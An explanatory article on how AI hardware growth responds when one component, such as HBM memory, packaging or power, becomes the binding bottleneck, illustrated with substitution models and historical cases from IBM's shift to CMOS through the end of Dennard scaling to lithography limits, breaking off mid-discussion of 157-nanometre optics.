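# How AI hardware scaling responds when one component becomes the bottleneck

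## What it means for one component to be the bottleneck

AI hardware scaling is the growth in the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It usually comes from both building more chips and making each chip faster. The common unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

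A fast chip is of little use without memory to supply it with data, and it can't run without electricity. Different firms provide these inputs and can expand production at different speeds, so sometimes one input falls behind. That input is the binding bottleneck if its shortage limits total output, so that more of any other input adds little. How much growth then slows depends mostly on whether something else can replace the scarce component and how long the switch takes.

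### The parts and who makes them

A current AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the advanced logic dies on process nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres (nodes are generations of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres, and each newer one has denser transistors). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit close to the logic die so that data arrives very fast. They are made of dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron make HBM in volume. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the two sit side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research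 institute that tracks AI computing.

A packaged chip still needs a system around it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists six types of chip in one rack from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. One is the GPU, Nvidia's name for the AI chip, and another is a general-purpose processor. The other four handle data traffic, and include a switch that links the GPUs and an Ethernet switch for the wider network. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report names contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron alongside the foundries and memory makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* adds storage, cooling, power delivery and the building. The electricity comes from the public grid or from generators at the data centre, known as behind-the-meter power. Because everything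 in the building uses electricity, the industry often sizes its projects by power. A gigawatt of AI capacity means the chips and servers that draw one gigawatt when running.

Few firms make each of the chip's own parts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the top HBM maker at about 57 percent of its market, TSMC at 90 percent of advanced packaging, and Taiwan at 92 percent of leading-edge logic. But the supply of an input can be concentrated without being short. Logic is as concentrated as packaging, yet Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic in 2025, against more than 90 percent of its CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply. Phones, personal computers and network chips took much of the remaining logic. AI chip designers could get more logic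 by outbidding the makers of those products, but HBM and CoWoS had few other buyers to outbid.

The 90 percent figure is better evidence of scarcity for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compares packaging use with estimated factory capacity, so a high share means the production lines are full. It measures HBM supply by the market's size in dollars, and the AI designers' share of that would be high even in a glut because few others buy HBM. The better evidence of a memory shortage is that all three producers had effectively sold out.

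### Fixed proportions and partial substitution

The simplest model of a bottleneck is a recipe. NVIDIA publishes one for a 100-megawatt data centre: 40,000 Rubin GPUs with 12 petabytes of HBM. Per GPU that comes to 2.5 kilowatts of site power and 300 gigabytes of memory. If nobody can alter these proportions, then

number of working GPUs = min(power / 2.5 kW, logic dies for that many GPUs, memory / 300 GB).

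Suppose a site has enough power and logic dies for 40,000 GPUs, but only 9 petabytes of memory arrive. The site can run 30,000 GPUs, leaving the logic for the other 10,000 and 25 megawatts of power unused. More logic would not help, but every further 300 gigabytes of memory would let the site run one more GPU, up to 12 petabytes. At that point the three limits coincide, and extra memory alone would not help either. Reddi (2026) uses the same idea in *MLSYS·IM*, a modelling tool for machine-learning systems, to identify the binding constraint, which is the one whose relaxation would raise throughput most. All the others are slack. The term "binding" comes from linear programming, where a constraint binds when the best attainable point lies on it.

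Real inputs can often replace each other a little. Economists describe the degree with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is near zero for fixed proportions and above one where replacement is easy. The standard formula that holds this elasticity constant is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)M^r)^(1/r), with elasticity = 1/(1 − r).

Y is output, K and M are the two inputs, a is the weight of K, and r is a number no greater than 1. As r falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches min(K, M). At r = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. In this example, the weights are equal, M is the scarce input and stays fixed at 1, and K rises from 1 to 10. Output starts at 1 in every case and ends at the following values.

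| Elasticity | Output when K = 10 | Limit as K grows without end | M's share of cost when K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 | 64% |
| 1 | 3.2 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | none | 24% |

The limit in the upper rows arises because r is negative when the elasticity is below one. As K grows, K^r shrinks towards zero and output approaches (1 − a)^(1/r) times M, which it cannot exceed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a similar result for AI research in which computers can do only some of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and half of the tasks left to people, research capacity cannot exceed four times the human labour, even with unlimited compute. If only a tenth of the tasks are left to people, the limit rises to a hundred times.

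An elasticity below one implies a ceiling on output, but that ceiling can be far above the starting level. At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling in the table is sixteen times the starting output, and a tenfold increase in K gets less than a fifth of the way there. A buyer notices the poor return on the plentiful input long before output nears any ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, with K at 10, a small extra amount of M adds a hundred times as much output as the same amount of K.

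*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human labour, compute and data. Any of these inputs may hold back the rest if they are strong complements, meaning that each is worth much less without the others. How strongly they complement each other is hard to measure. For research compute and labour, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 under one specification and about −0.10, in effect zero, under another.

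The last column of the table gives indirect evidence about the elasticity. If each input's price equals the value its last unit adds, an input that becomes scarcer takes a rising share of cost when the elasticity is below one and a falling share when it is above one. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed at 13 to 14 percent. This is consistent with a low elasticity, but it can't be read as an estimate because the chips also changed. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the earlier H200.

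### The same limit inside one chip

Memory can hold back AI computing in another way. Too few HBM stacks limit how many chips TSMC can package; too little bandwidth (bytes per second between memory and logic) limits how fast each finished chip runs. Engineers analyse bandwidth with the roofline model, which dates from 2009 and is the fixed-proportions formula over again:

attainable speed = min(I × bandwidth, peak FLOP per second).

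Here I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it loads from memory. The ridge point, the intensity at which the two limits meet, is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary processor that can do 10^12 operations and load 50 × 10^9 bytes per second, which puts its ridge point at 20 operations per byte. The arithmetic units sit idle some of the time if a program performs fewer than 20 operations per byte, and some bandwidth goes unused if it performs more.

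Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit a language model, depending on the stage of its work. When a model processes a user's prompt, it handles many words together in large matrix multiplications and can come close to the chip's peak speed. When it writes the answer, it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has to read its weights again for each. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this stage at one to two operations per byte. The ridge of Nvidia's H800 is about 295 operations per byte, according to the paper *GQLA* (2026). At one operation per byte, the H800 therefore reaches about 0.3% of its peak speed, and doubling its arithmetic speed would not make this stage faster.

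In an example from Reddi, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. It does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of one H100 GPU, so an operator splits it over two, each of which reads 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading all the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits a single user to 48 tokens per second however fast the logic dies are.

Operators avoid much of this by batching, which means serving many users together so that each weight is loaded once and used for all of them. Batching raises the program's intensity and moves it towards the ridge. Hardware designers can move the ridge instead. The H20-3e, a chip Nvidia made to comply with American export rules, has more bandwidth than the H800 and about a seventh of its arithmetic speed, which puts its ridge near 31. Software tuned for the H800 is limited by arithmetic speed on the H20-3e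 and leaves memory bandwidth unused. The bottleneck therefore depends as much on the program as on the chip.

### Five responses and the time they take

When an input runs short, its users can respond in five ways. They can take it from other users, usually by paying more, or expand supply with new production lines, factories or power plants. They can substitute another component for the scarce one. They can redesign the system so that it needs its inputs in different proportions, as the makers of the H20-3e did for legal reasons. Finally, they can economise by using better algorithms to get the same result with less computation or less traffic to memory.

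In the formula, reallocation and expansion raise M. Substitution uses K in place of M as far as the elasticity permits, and redesign can change both the weight a and the elasticity. Economising gets more useful work from the same inputs. In practice these categories overlap. For example, a new attention mechanism (attention is the step that relates each new token to the text before it) may be an algorithm, but engineers often choose it to suit the ridge point of a particular chip.

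These responses differ in speed, so the elasticity is low over a few months and higher over several years. Once engineers have laid out a chip, its proportions are nearly fixed. Each Rubin GPU package has eight HBM stacks, for example, and a factory cannot ship it with five stacks and extra logic. Components already in production also take time to become finished chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that TSMC finishes a logic die about ten weeks before the completed chip ships, and that memory enters the package about eight weeks before. Over a few months, the fixed-proportions row of the table is therefore nearly accurate, apart from what software can do. Over several years, designers can choose another kind of memory or another ratio of memory to logic, and software teams can rewrite their models around it.

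The elasticity of supply measures how much more of an input producers supply when its price rises. It also grows with time. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg describes a case where both elasticities were low at first. Until the 1850s, skilled craftsmen made all of Britain's military firearms. Training more of them took time, so higher pay could not quickly increase their number. Each time the government needed guns in a hurry, the craftsmen struck or threatened to strike for higher wages, and on the eve of the Crimean War in 1854 supplies almost completely broke down. The government then sent a commission to the United States, bought gunmaking machinery there and installed it at the Enfield arsenal to do the craftsmen's work.

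### Shortages as a guide to invention

Rosenberg (1969) tells that story in *The Direction of Technological Change* as part of a larger argument about why engineers search in one direction and not another. A firm gains from cutting any cost, so the general wish to save money cannot explain the choice. Rosenberg argues that something has to focus engineers' attention, and that a bottleneck does this very well because it is obvious and costly, and the market for a solution already exists.

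Many of his examples are imbalances between parts of one machine. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates demonstrated cutting tools made of a new steel alloy that worked at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22 for heavy cuts in hard metal. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain or turn fast enough. Over the next decade lathe makers rebuilt nearly every other part of the machine and made improvements the new tools didn't require, such as gears that let an operator change speed with a lever. In other examples, war cut off a supply. Germany lost its imports of Chilean nitrates in the First World War and perfected nitrogen fixation. The United States lost its supply of Asian natural rubber in the Second World War and built a synthetic rubber industry.

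A bottleneck can direct engineers to a problem that may have no solution. In most of Rosenberg's cases somebody found an answer, but he grants that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and he concludes only that "new constraints have sometimes proven beneficial". He also describes how sixteenth-century armourers knew that firearms were their problem and worked on it with great ingenuity, but protection against bullets required more weight than a man could carry. A suit from 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, infantry commonly wore a leather jerkin instead.

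Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, called the lagging part of a system a "reverse salient", after a section of a military front that has fallen behind the rest of the line. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he gave the example of Edison's electric lighting, which could not develop as a system until its filaments lasted longer. Hughes preferred his term because he found "bottleneck" too rigid and too simple. Unlike the fixed neck of a bottle, a section of a front lags only relative to its neighbours, so it can start to lag because they have advanced.

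A component can become the bottleneck because the technology around it improves, as happened to the ship's compass. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) describes how shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. Better guns made compass errors more serious, since a small error in direction meant a wide miss at longer range. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Hughes generalized this into a model in which improving some components causes faults in others, so inventors have new problems to solve for as long as the improvements continue.

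When the supply of a scarce AI hardware component recovers, total output may not, because another component may then be in short supply. A forecast that holds the scarce component fixed while extending the growth of every other component also leaves out people's efforts to relieve the shortage, though those efforts may fail, as the armourers found.

### Three meanings of resumed scaling

Whether scaling resumed after a bottleneck sounds like a question of fact, but people mean at least three things by it.

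The old measure may recover, meaning that the quantity that had stalled grows again at about its former pace. "Recover" is still ambiguous, because growth can return to its old rate without the quantity returning to its old trend. If computing capacity doubles every year, stalls for one year, and then resumes doubling, it will be half of what the old trend would have given in every later year, unless it grows faster than before for long enough to catch up.

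A different measure can also take over. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site performs 160 × 10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^21 on 4-bit numbers when running models, more than twelve times as many. A graph that switches from the first figure to the second partway through will show a leap in speed, but some of that leap is a change of unit. The switch may be legitimate if the new measure tracks something users care about, which depends on whether models work as well with 4-bit numbers.

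Lastly, output may keep growing at higher cost. If capacity doubles while spending triples, each unit of computing costs 50% more. Buyers with enough revenue can sustain this for years, and a graph of installed capacity will show no interruption even though the bottleneck is raising prices.

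## Heat limits: from bipolar to CMOS transistors, and from faster clocks to parallel chips

A chip turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, and it fails if the heat can't escape fast enough. Heat became the bottleneck on processor speed around 1990 and again around 2005. The first time, computer makers switched from bipolar transistors to CMOS transistors, which ran cooler. The second time, they had no cooler transistor ready, so they redesigned their chips to do more work in parallel.

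### Why bipolar mainframes ran hot

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a processor contains thousands to billions of them. Until the mid-1990s, IBM built its fastest mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines rely on, from bipolar transistors. In a bipolar transistor, a small current controls a larger one. IBM's engineers wired these transistors into emitter-coupled logic (ECL), the fastest type of circuit available. Tak Ning, who joined IBM's new bipolar transistor research group in 1977, explained in a 2023 retrospective that ECL ran hot because a fixed current always flows through each gate, the small circuit that performs one logical operation. The input only determines which of two branches the current takes, so the gate draws the same power when idle as when switching.

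This constant draw limited how many gates could share a chip. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*, the mainframe chips of 1990 held 10,000 to 20,000 gates and drew 20 to 30 watts, or 1 to 3 milliwatts per gate. At that rate, a million gates would draw one to three kilowatts even when idle. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) reports about 85,000 transistors on one bipolar chip from IBM's top range. Intel's 486, a personal computer processor of the same period, had more than a million.

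Shrinking bipolar transistors made them faster but didn't reduce the heat they produced. In 1979 Ning's colleagues worked out how an ECL circuit changes as its dimensions shrink. If they shrink by a factor of 1.4, for example, the circuit becomes 1.4 times faster and takes up half the area, but it needs the same current. The supply voltage can't fall much, because the voltage that turns the transistor on hardly depends on its size (a tenfold cut in area changes it by only 60 millivolts). Each circuit therefore uses as much power as before, and because twice as many fit in the same space, the heat per unit area doubles. So IBM's researchers knew about the limit some fifteen years before the company stopped making bipolar mainframes.

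The alternative was CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, in which the voltage on an electrode switches the transistor. A CMOS gate pairs two opposite types of transistor, one of which blocks the current whenever the gate is at rest, so the gate draws significant power only when it switches. Ning considers this the fundamental reason CMOS replaced bipolar transistors, since designers could add mostly idle circuits without needing much more cooling.

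### Three years to catch up

CMOS was much slower than ECL at first. Before the new mainframes shipped, Tech Monitor, a computer industry news service, reported that the first CMOS processor ran at about 70 percent of the speed of a single-processor mainframe IBM had launched in 1982. IBM planned to compensate by joining as many as 192 processors in a cluster, which required rewriting its system software. It expected CMOS speeds to double every two years and match ECL by the late 1990s. It also hinted that the chips cost about a tenth as much as their ECL equivalents.

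The forecast was accurate. IBM engineers Slegel and Averill (1999) recount in *IBM's S/390 G5 Microprocessor Design* that the company announced its first CMOS machines of this kind in 1994 and a new generation each year afterward. Meanwhile, IBM kept shipping bipolar machines to customers who needed the speed. The fourth CMOS generation, the G4, matched the performance of the last bipolar mainframe in 1997. A year later, the G5 more than doubled the G4's performance.

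The table gives the fastest model in each generation, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Most of these ratings are outside analysts' estimates.

| Generation | Year | Most processors | Highest speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last bipolar | 1994 | 10 | 468 |
| CMOS G1 | 1994 | 6 | 66 |
| CMOS G2 | 1995 | 10 | 171 |
| CMOS G3 | 1996 | 10 | 374 |
| CMOS G4 | 1997 | 10 | 447 |
| CMOS G5 | 1998 | 10 | 1,069 |
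| CMOS G6 | 1999 | 12 | 1,644 |

The largest first-generation CMOS machine was one-seventh as fast as the bipolar machine, partly because it had fewer processors. Per processor, the gap was a little over fourfold, or about two doublings. *IBM zSeries Mainframes*, by IBM's Charles Webb, shows single-processor performance doubling every 12 to 24 months with CMOS and every four to five years with bipolar. At the CMOS rate, two doublings should take two to four years, and IBM took three.

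IBM caught up sooner because it had stopped improving its own bipolar machines, while Hitachi kept developing its own. Hitachi combined bipolar and CMOS circuits on the same chip and, according to the Japanese museum, got three to four times the speed of the one-chip CMOS processors that IBM and Fujitsu had chosen. In a 1998 article, Timothy Prickett Morgan put Hitachi's Skyline at 150 MIPS per processor. IBM's CMOS processors had reached 45 and then 63 MIPS over the previous few years, and the fastest G5 reached about 125 at its launch. By Hitachi's own surveys, about 4 percent of mainframe customers bought 40 percent of all new capacity each year, and Hitachi was taking half of that business. "Skyline has been taking it out of us over the past few years," an IBM general manager admitted. Tech Monitor later reported that IBM's processors had drawn level with Skyline, and the museum dates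 this to 1999. IBM took four years to surpass its own bipolar machines and about five to match the best one on the market. Hitachi was already using IBM's CMOS chips in another line of mainframes, and CMOS then replaced bipolar at the top of the range too.

Customers who didn't need the fastest processors benefited immediately. IBM's *Practical technology*, a sales page from 1996, advertises a CMOS server that uses 97 percent less energy and 94 percent less floor space than a large bipolar model from 1991. Electronics Cooling's *Low temperature electronic cooling* (2000) describes a CMOS system, the G4, with all its central logic in one module, while a comparable bipolar system needed 56 modules on 14 boards.

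The switch to CMOS relieved the heat problem only briefly. IBM already refrigerated the processor module of its fastest G4, and Slegel and Averill report that the G5 ran at 500 megahertz with a chiller but at no more than 417 with air cooling. Electronics Cooling's *Evolution of Air and Water Cooling for Electronic Systems* traces how power and packing density rose again until IBM returned to water cooling for a supercomputer in 2008.

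### The rule that kept power density constant

Until the early 2000s CMOS had an advantage that bipolar circuits lacked: its voltage could fall as its dimensions did. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out the consequences in a 1974 paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. The power a CMOS gate uses for switching is proportional to

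C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the gate by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip performs per second.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k. The area of each capacitor falls by k² while its insulating layer becomes k times thinner, so C falls by k. If they also reduce the voltage by k, V² falls by k². The current falls by k, and so does the switching time, which is proportional to CV divided by the current, so the clock can run k times faster. Power per gate is multiplied by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Each square millimetre fits k² times as many gates, so power per unit area stays the same.

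A typical new process node shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, which doubled the number of gates per unit area. The table compares one such step under Dennard's rule with the same step at a fixed voltage. Each entry is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per gate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
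| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per gate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gates per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Power per unit area** | **1** | **2** | **1.4** |

Under the rule, each generation did 2.8 times as much switching as the last in the same area, with no extra heat. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink and faster clock double the power density, as they did in ECL, and five generations would raise it 32-fold. Even at a constant clock speed, power density rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation as long as all the gates keep switching.

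Slides from IBM Research (2009) describe CMOS power density as constant from 1980 to 1995, while supply voltages fell. Real chips followed this pattern only loosely. Designers often raised clock frequencies faster than constant power density allowed, which is one reason personal computer processors needed large fans well before voltages stopped falling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A CMOS transistor turns on when the voltage on its control electrode passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. With a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the margin is 0.7 volts. Halving the supply to 0.5 volts without changing the threshold cuts the margin to 0.2 volts and makes the transistor much slower. So if designers wanted to lower the supply voltage without losing speed, they had to lower the threshold too.

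But a transistor below its threshold still leaks some current. Thermal motion gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier meant to stop them, and their number grows exponentially as the barrier gets lower. At room temperature, the threshold has to fall by at least 60 millivolts for leakage to grow tenfold, and in real transistors the figure is usually somewhat higher. If it is 100 millivolts, cutting the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies leakage by a hundred. The 60-millivolt minimum is kT/q times the natural logarithm of ten. It depends only on the temperature and two constants of nature, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor. The same quantity had kept the supply voltage of bipolar circuits almost fixed.

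For years, leakage was so small that designers could let it grow in exchange for speed. According to Ning, this ended at the 65-nanometre node, when designers capped leakage at 100 nanoamperes per micrometre of transistor width. Even at that cap, a billion transistors, each 0.2 micrometres wide and running on a 1-volt supply, would waste 20 watts through leakage. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) also notes how hard it is to lower the voltage below about 1 volt.

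Engineers had also foreseen this limit. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, points out that the 1974 paper already mentioned leakage below the threshold. Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi discussed it at length in a 1995 paper and expected it to remain manageable until 2004, which was about right. The comment adds that nobody could know in advance whether someone would find a way around it.

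### Clocks stall and processors multiply

Intel's first Pentium, in 1993, ran at up to 66 megahertz. By late 2004 the Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 gigahertz, an increase of about 42 percent a year. Intel had hoped to take that design to 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled both the planned successor and a 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later its fastest desktop processor could run at 6.2 gigahertz for short periods, an increase of about 2.5 percent a year. IBM's mainframes kept getting faster clocks for a little longer, but their top speed was 5.5 gigahertz in both 2012 and 2025. Sources date the halt differently because it did not reach every product line at once. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* dates it to 2007.

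Better cooling could not restore the old growth. Refrigeration that makes transistors 100 °C colder improves performance by 10 to 30 percent, according to Electronics Cooling, and the equipment takes up 15 to 30 percent of the system's volume. In December 1999 a company called Kryotech sold the first 1-gigahertz personal computer by cooling an AMD chip to −40 °C. About three months later AMD was selling 1-gigahertz chips that needed no refrigeration. While clock speeds were rising by 40 percent a year, extreme cooling gave buyers faster machines a few months early. Once clock speeds had stalled, it could provide a one-time increase but not continuing growth.

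Manufacturers could still put twice as many transistors on each new generation of chips, so they used the extra transistors for additional processors, or cores. This saves power because a slower core can also run at a lower voltage. If a designer reduces clock speed and voltage by 20 percent each, the core's switching power falls to 0.8³, or 51 percent, of its original level. Two of these cores use about as much power as the original one and can do 1.6 times as much work, if software can divide the work between them. AMD and Intel began selling dual-core processors for personal computers in 2005.

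The change also had causes other than heat. While clocks were still rising fast, Microprocessor Report (1999) described a disagreement about where to find parallel work. Intel and HP had designed a new family of processors to execute six or more instructions at a time from a single program. IBM believed that server software had too little parallelism of that kind and that more was available between threads, which are separate streams of instructions that can run side by side. It also argued that processors spent far more time waiting than working. IBM released POWER4, with two cores on one die, in 2001, and Intel eventually discontinued the rival design.

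### Amdahl's law

How much a program gains from extra cores depends on how much of it can run in parallel. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who had worked at IBM, made the argument in 1967. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be spread over N processors and the rest has to run on one, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

A program that is 95 percent parallel runs 9.1 times faster on 16 processors than on one, and 19.6 times faster on 1,000. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the serial 5 percent still takes as long as before and becomes the bottleneck.

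Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that people with larger computers usually tackle larger problems. In many scientific programs, the parallel part grows with the problem while the serial part hardly changes, so p, the parallel fraction of the work, moves closer to one. Gustafson and colleagues reported speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by enlarging the problem to match. Both results are correct. Amdahl's formula applies to finishing the same task sooner, such as opening a spreadsheet, while Gustafson's applies to doing more work in the same time, such as computing a finer weather forecast.

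### The dark silicon forecast

Even a perfectly parallel program needs power for every core it uses. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues studied how much of a chip could be switched on without exceeding its power limit. They combined industry projections for transistors with measurements from more than 150 processors, then modelled the best possible multicore chip of fixed size and power over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. They covered both ordinary processors and GPU-like designs.

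They forecast that 21 percent of a chip would have to stay off at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Over the five generations, a set of common parallel programs would become only 7.9 times faster on average, compared with 32 times if speed doubled each generation. In the table above, which holds voltage and clock fixed, only 18 percent of the gates could switch after five generations. The forecast was milder partly because it assumed that voltage would still fall slowly.

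GPUs allow a rough check of the forecast. Nvidia rated its M2090 of 2011, made at 40 nanometres, at 1.33 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 225 watts. Its A100 of 2020, a 7-nanometre chip, is rated at 19.5 trillion and 400 watts. Operations per watt rose by a factor of 8.2, close to the forecast 7.9. The match may be partly luck, because the forecast was about whole programs and these ratings are theoretical peaks. Still, it suggests the forecast was about right for general-purpose arithmetic.

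Designers still found ways to use silicon that would otherwise have sat dark. They ran more of it slowly. The A100 has 6,912 arithmetic units to the M2090's 512, but its clock is only about 8 percent faster. They also used area for memory, which switches less often than logic, and for circuits that do one job efficiently. The A100's matrix-multiplication units, for example, reach 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is sixteen times the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, though part of the gain comes from the shorter numbers. The forecast was for parallel programs in general, so it had little bearing on a program made almost entirely of matrix multiplication.

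### Why neural networks suited GPUs

Neural networks are programs of this kind. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a table of learned weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 256 examples together has to calculate about a million sums of 4,096 products each, or about 4.3 billion multiplications. None of these sums depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at once. The units also follow the same instructions, so many of them can share one control circuit, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic.

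Some of the work remains serial, because the layers have to run in order and each update of the weights during training has to finish before the next begins. But developers can use wider layers and larger batches of examples, which add much more parallel work than serial work, as in Gustafson's argument. That helps explain why larger models made good use of larger machines. Writing an answer one token at a time is less parallel, and memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

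Nvidia developed GPUs for video game graphics, not to solve computing's heat problem. The colour of each pixel in a game is also a largely independent calculation. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made GPUs much easier to use for other purposes. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained a type of neural network up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor, which cut the time for one large network from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers to adopt both neural networks and GPUs.

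CMOS had a similar history: it matured in cheaper products before IBM needed it for mainframes. In both cases, the replacement technology already existed in another market when the heat limit arrived. Without such a market, progress might have paused for longer. The slowdown in ordinary processors also made GPUs more attractive. When processors improved by 52 percent a year, they could catch up with a fixed tenfold advantage in five and a half years, so a programmer might reasonably wait instead of rewriting the software. At 12 percent a year, catching up takes twenty years.

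### Which kind of scaling continued

Single-thread performance grew much more slowly after Dennard's rule failed. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that the performance of a single processor grew by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. Growth then fell to 23 percent a year until 2011, about 12 percent until 2015 and 3.5 percent in the next few years. Compounded from 2003 to 2018, these rates give a ninefold improvement, whereas the old rate would have given more than 500-fold. Newer processors have improved faster than 3.5 percent in some years, but none has begun to close that gap, so a program whose steps each depend on the one before still runs far slower than it would have if the old trend had continued.

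The claim holds up much better for parallel arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 (2022) performs 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, 50 times as many as the M2090 did eleven years earlier. That is growth of about 43 percent a year, not far below the old rate for single processors, and the increase is much larger if the matrix units are included. In mainframes, CMOS restored growth in the original measure, the speed of one processor running existing customer software. After 2005, growth continued in a different measure instead, and software developers had to rewrite their programs to benefit from it.

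Part of the GPU growth came from letting each chip use more power. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, three times as much as the M2090, and the improvement per watt is 16-fold, or 29 percent a year. Nvidia's Rubin needs 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, including the equipment around the chip. Air cannot carry away that much heat from a densely packed rack, so operators cool these machines with liquid, as mainframe owners did in 1990.

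## Limits to shrinking: late EUV machines, vertical flash memory, and memory cells that stalled

Chips kept gaining transistors even after their clock speeds stalled. This required chipmakers to print ever finer patterns on silicon, but the EUV machines they were counting on arrived about ten years late. Memory makers ran into a separate limit, because a memory cell can be too small to work even when a machine can still print it. Makers of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, got past this limit within a few years by stacking cells vertically. Makers of DRAM and SRAM, the two kinds of memory that supply a processor with data, have so far found only partial remedies.

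### How finely a machine can print

Chipmakers print patterns with light. A lamp or laser shines through a mask that carries the pattern, and a lens projects a smaller image of it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Diffraction blurs the image, which limits how close together the lines can be:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the coating, the mask and the angle of the illumination. For a single exposure, k1 can't go below 0.25. Yoon (2015), in slides from IBM, puts it at 0.30 to 0.35 for DRAM and 0.27 to 0.30 for flat flash memory. Because k1 was already near its limit, engineers needed a shorter wavelength or a larger NA. At a k1 of 0.3, the main options compare as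 follows.

| Light | NA | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, dry lens | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| 157 nm, dry lens | 0.93 | 51 nm |
| 193 nm, water under the lens | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 0.33 | 12 nm |

### Why 157-nanometre light lost

The chip industry planned a 2007 switch from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light. Intel, one of the first companies to back the change, dropped it in May 2003, mostly because of problems with the lenses. Burnett, Levine and Shirley describe calcium fluoride and similar crystals as potentially the only materials suitable for 157-nanometre optics in *Intrinsic Birefringence in Crystalline Optical Materials*. But calcium fluoride bends light by different amounts depending on the light's polarisation, which blurs the image. According to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), engineers had blamed stress in the crystal and expected a stress-free crystal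 to fix the problem, until they learned that the effect is intrinsic to the material.

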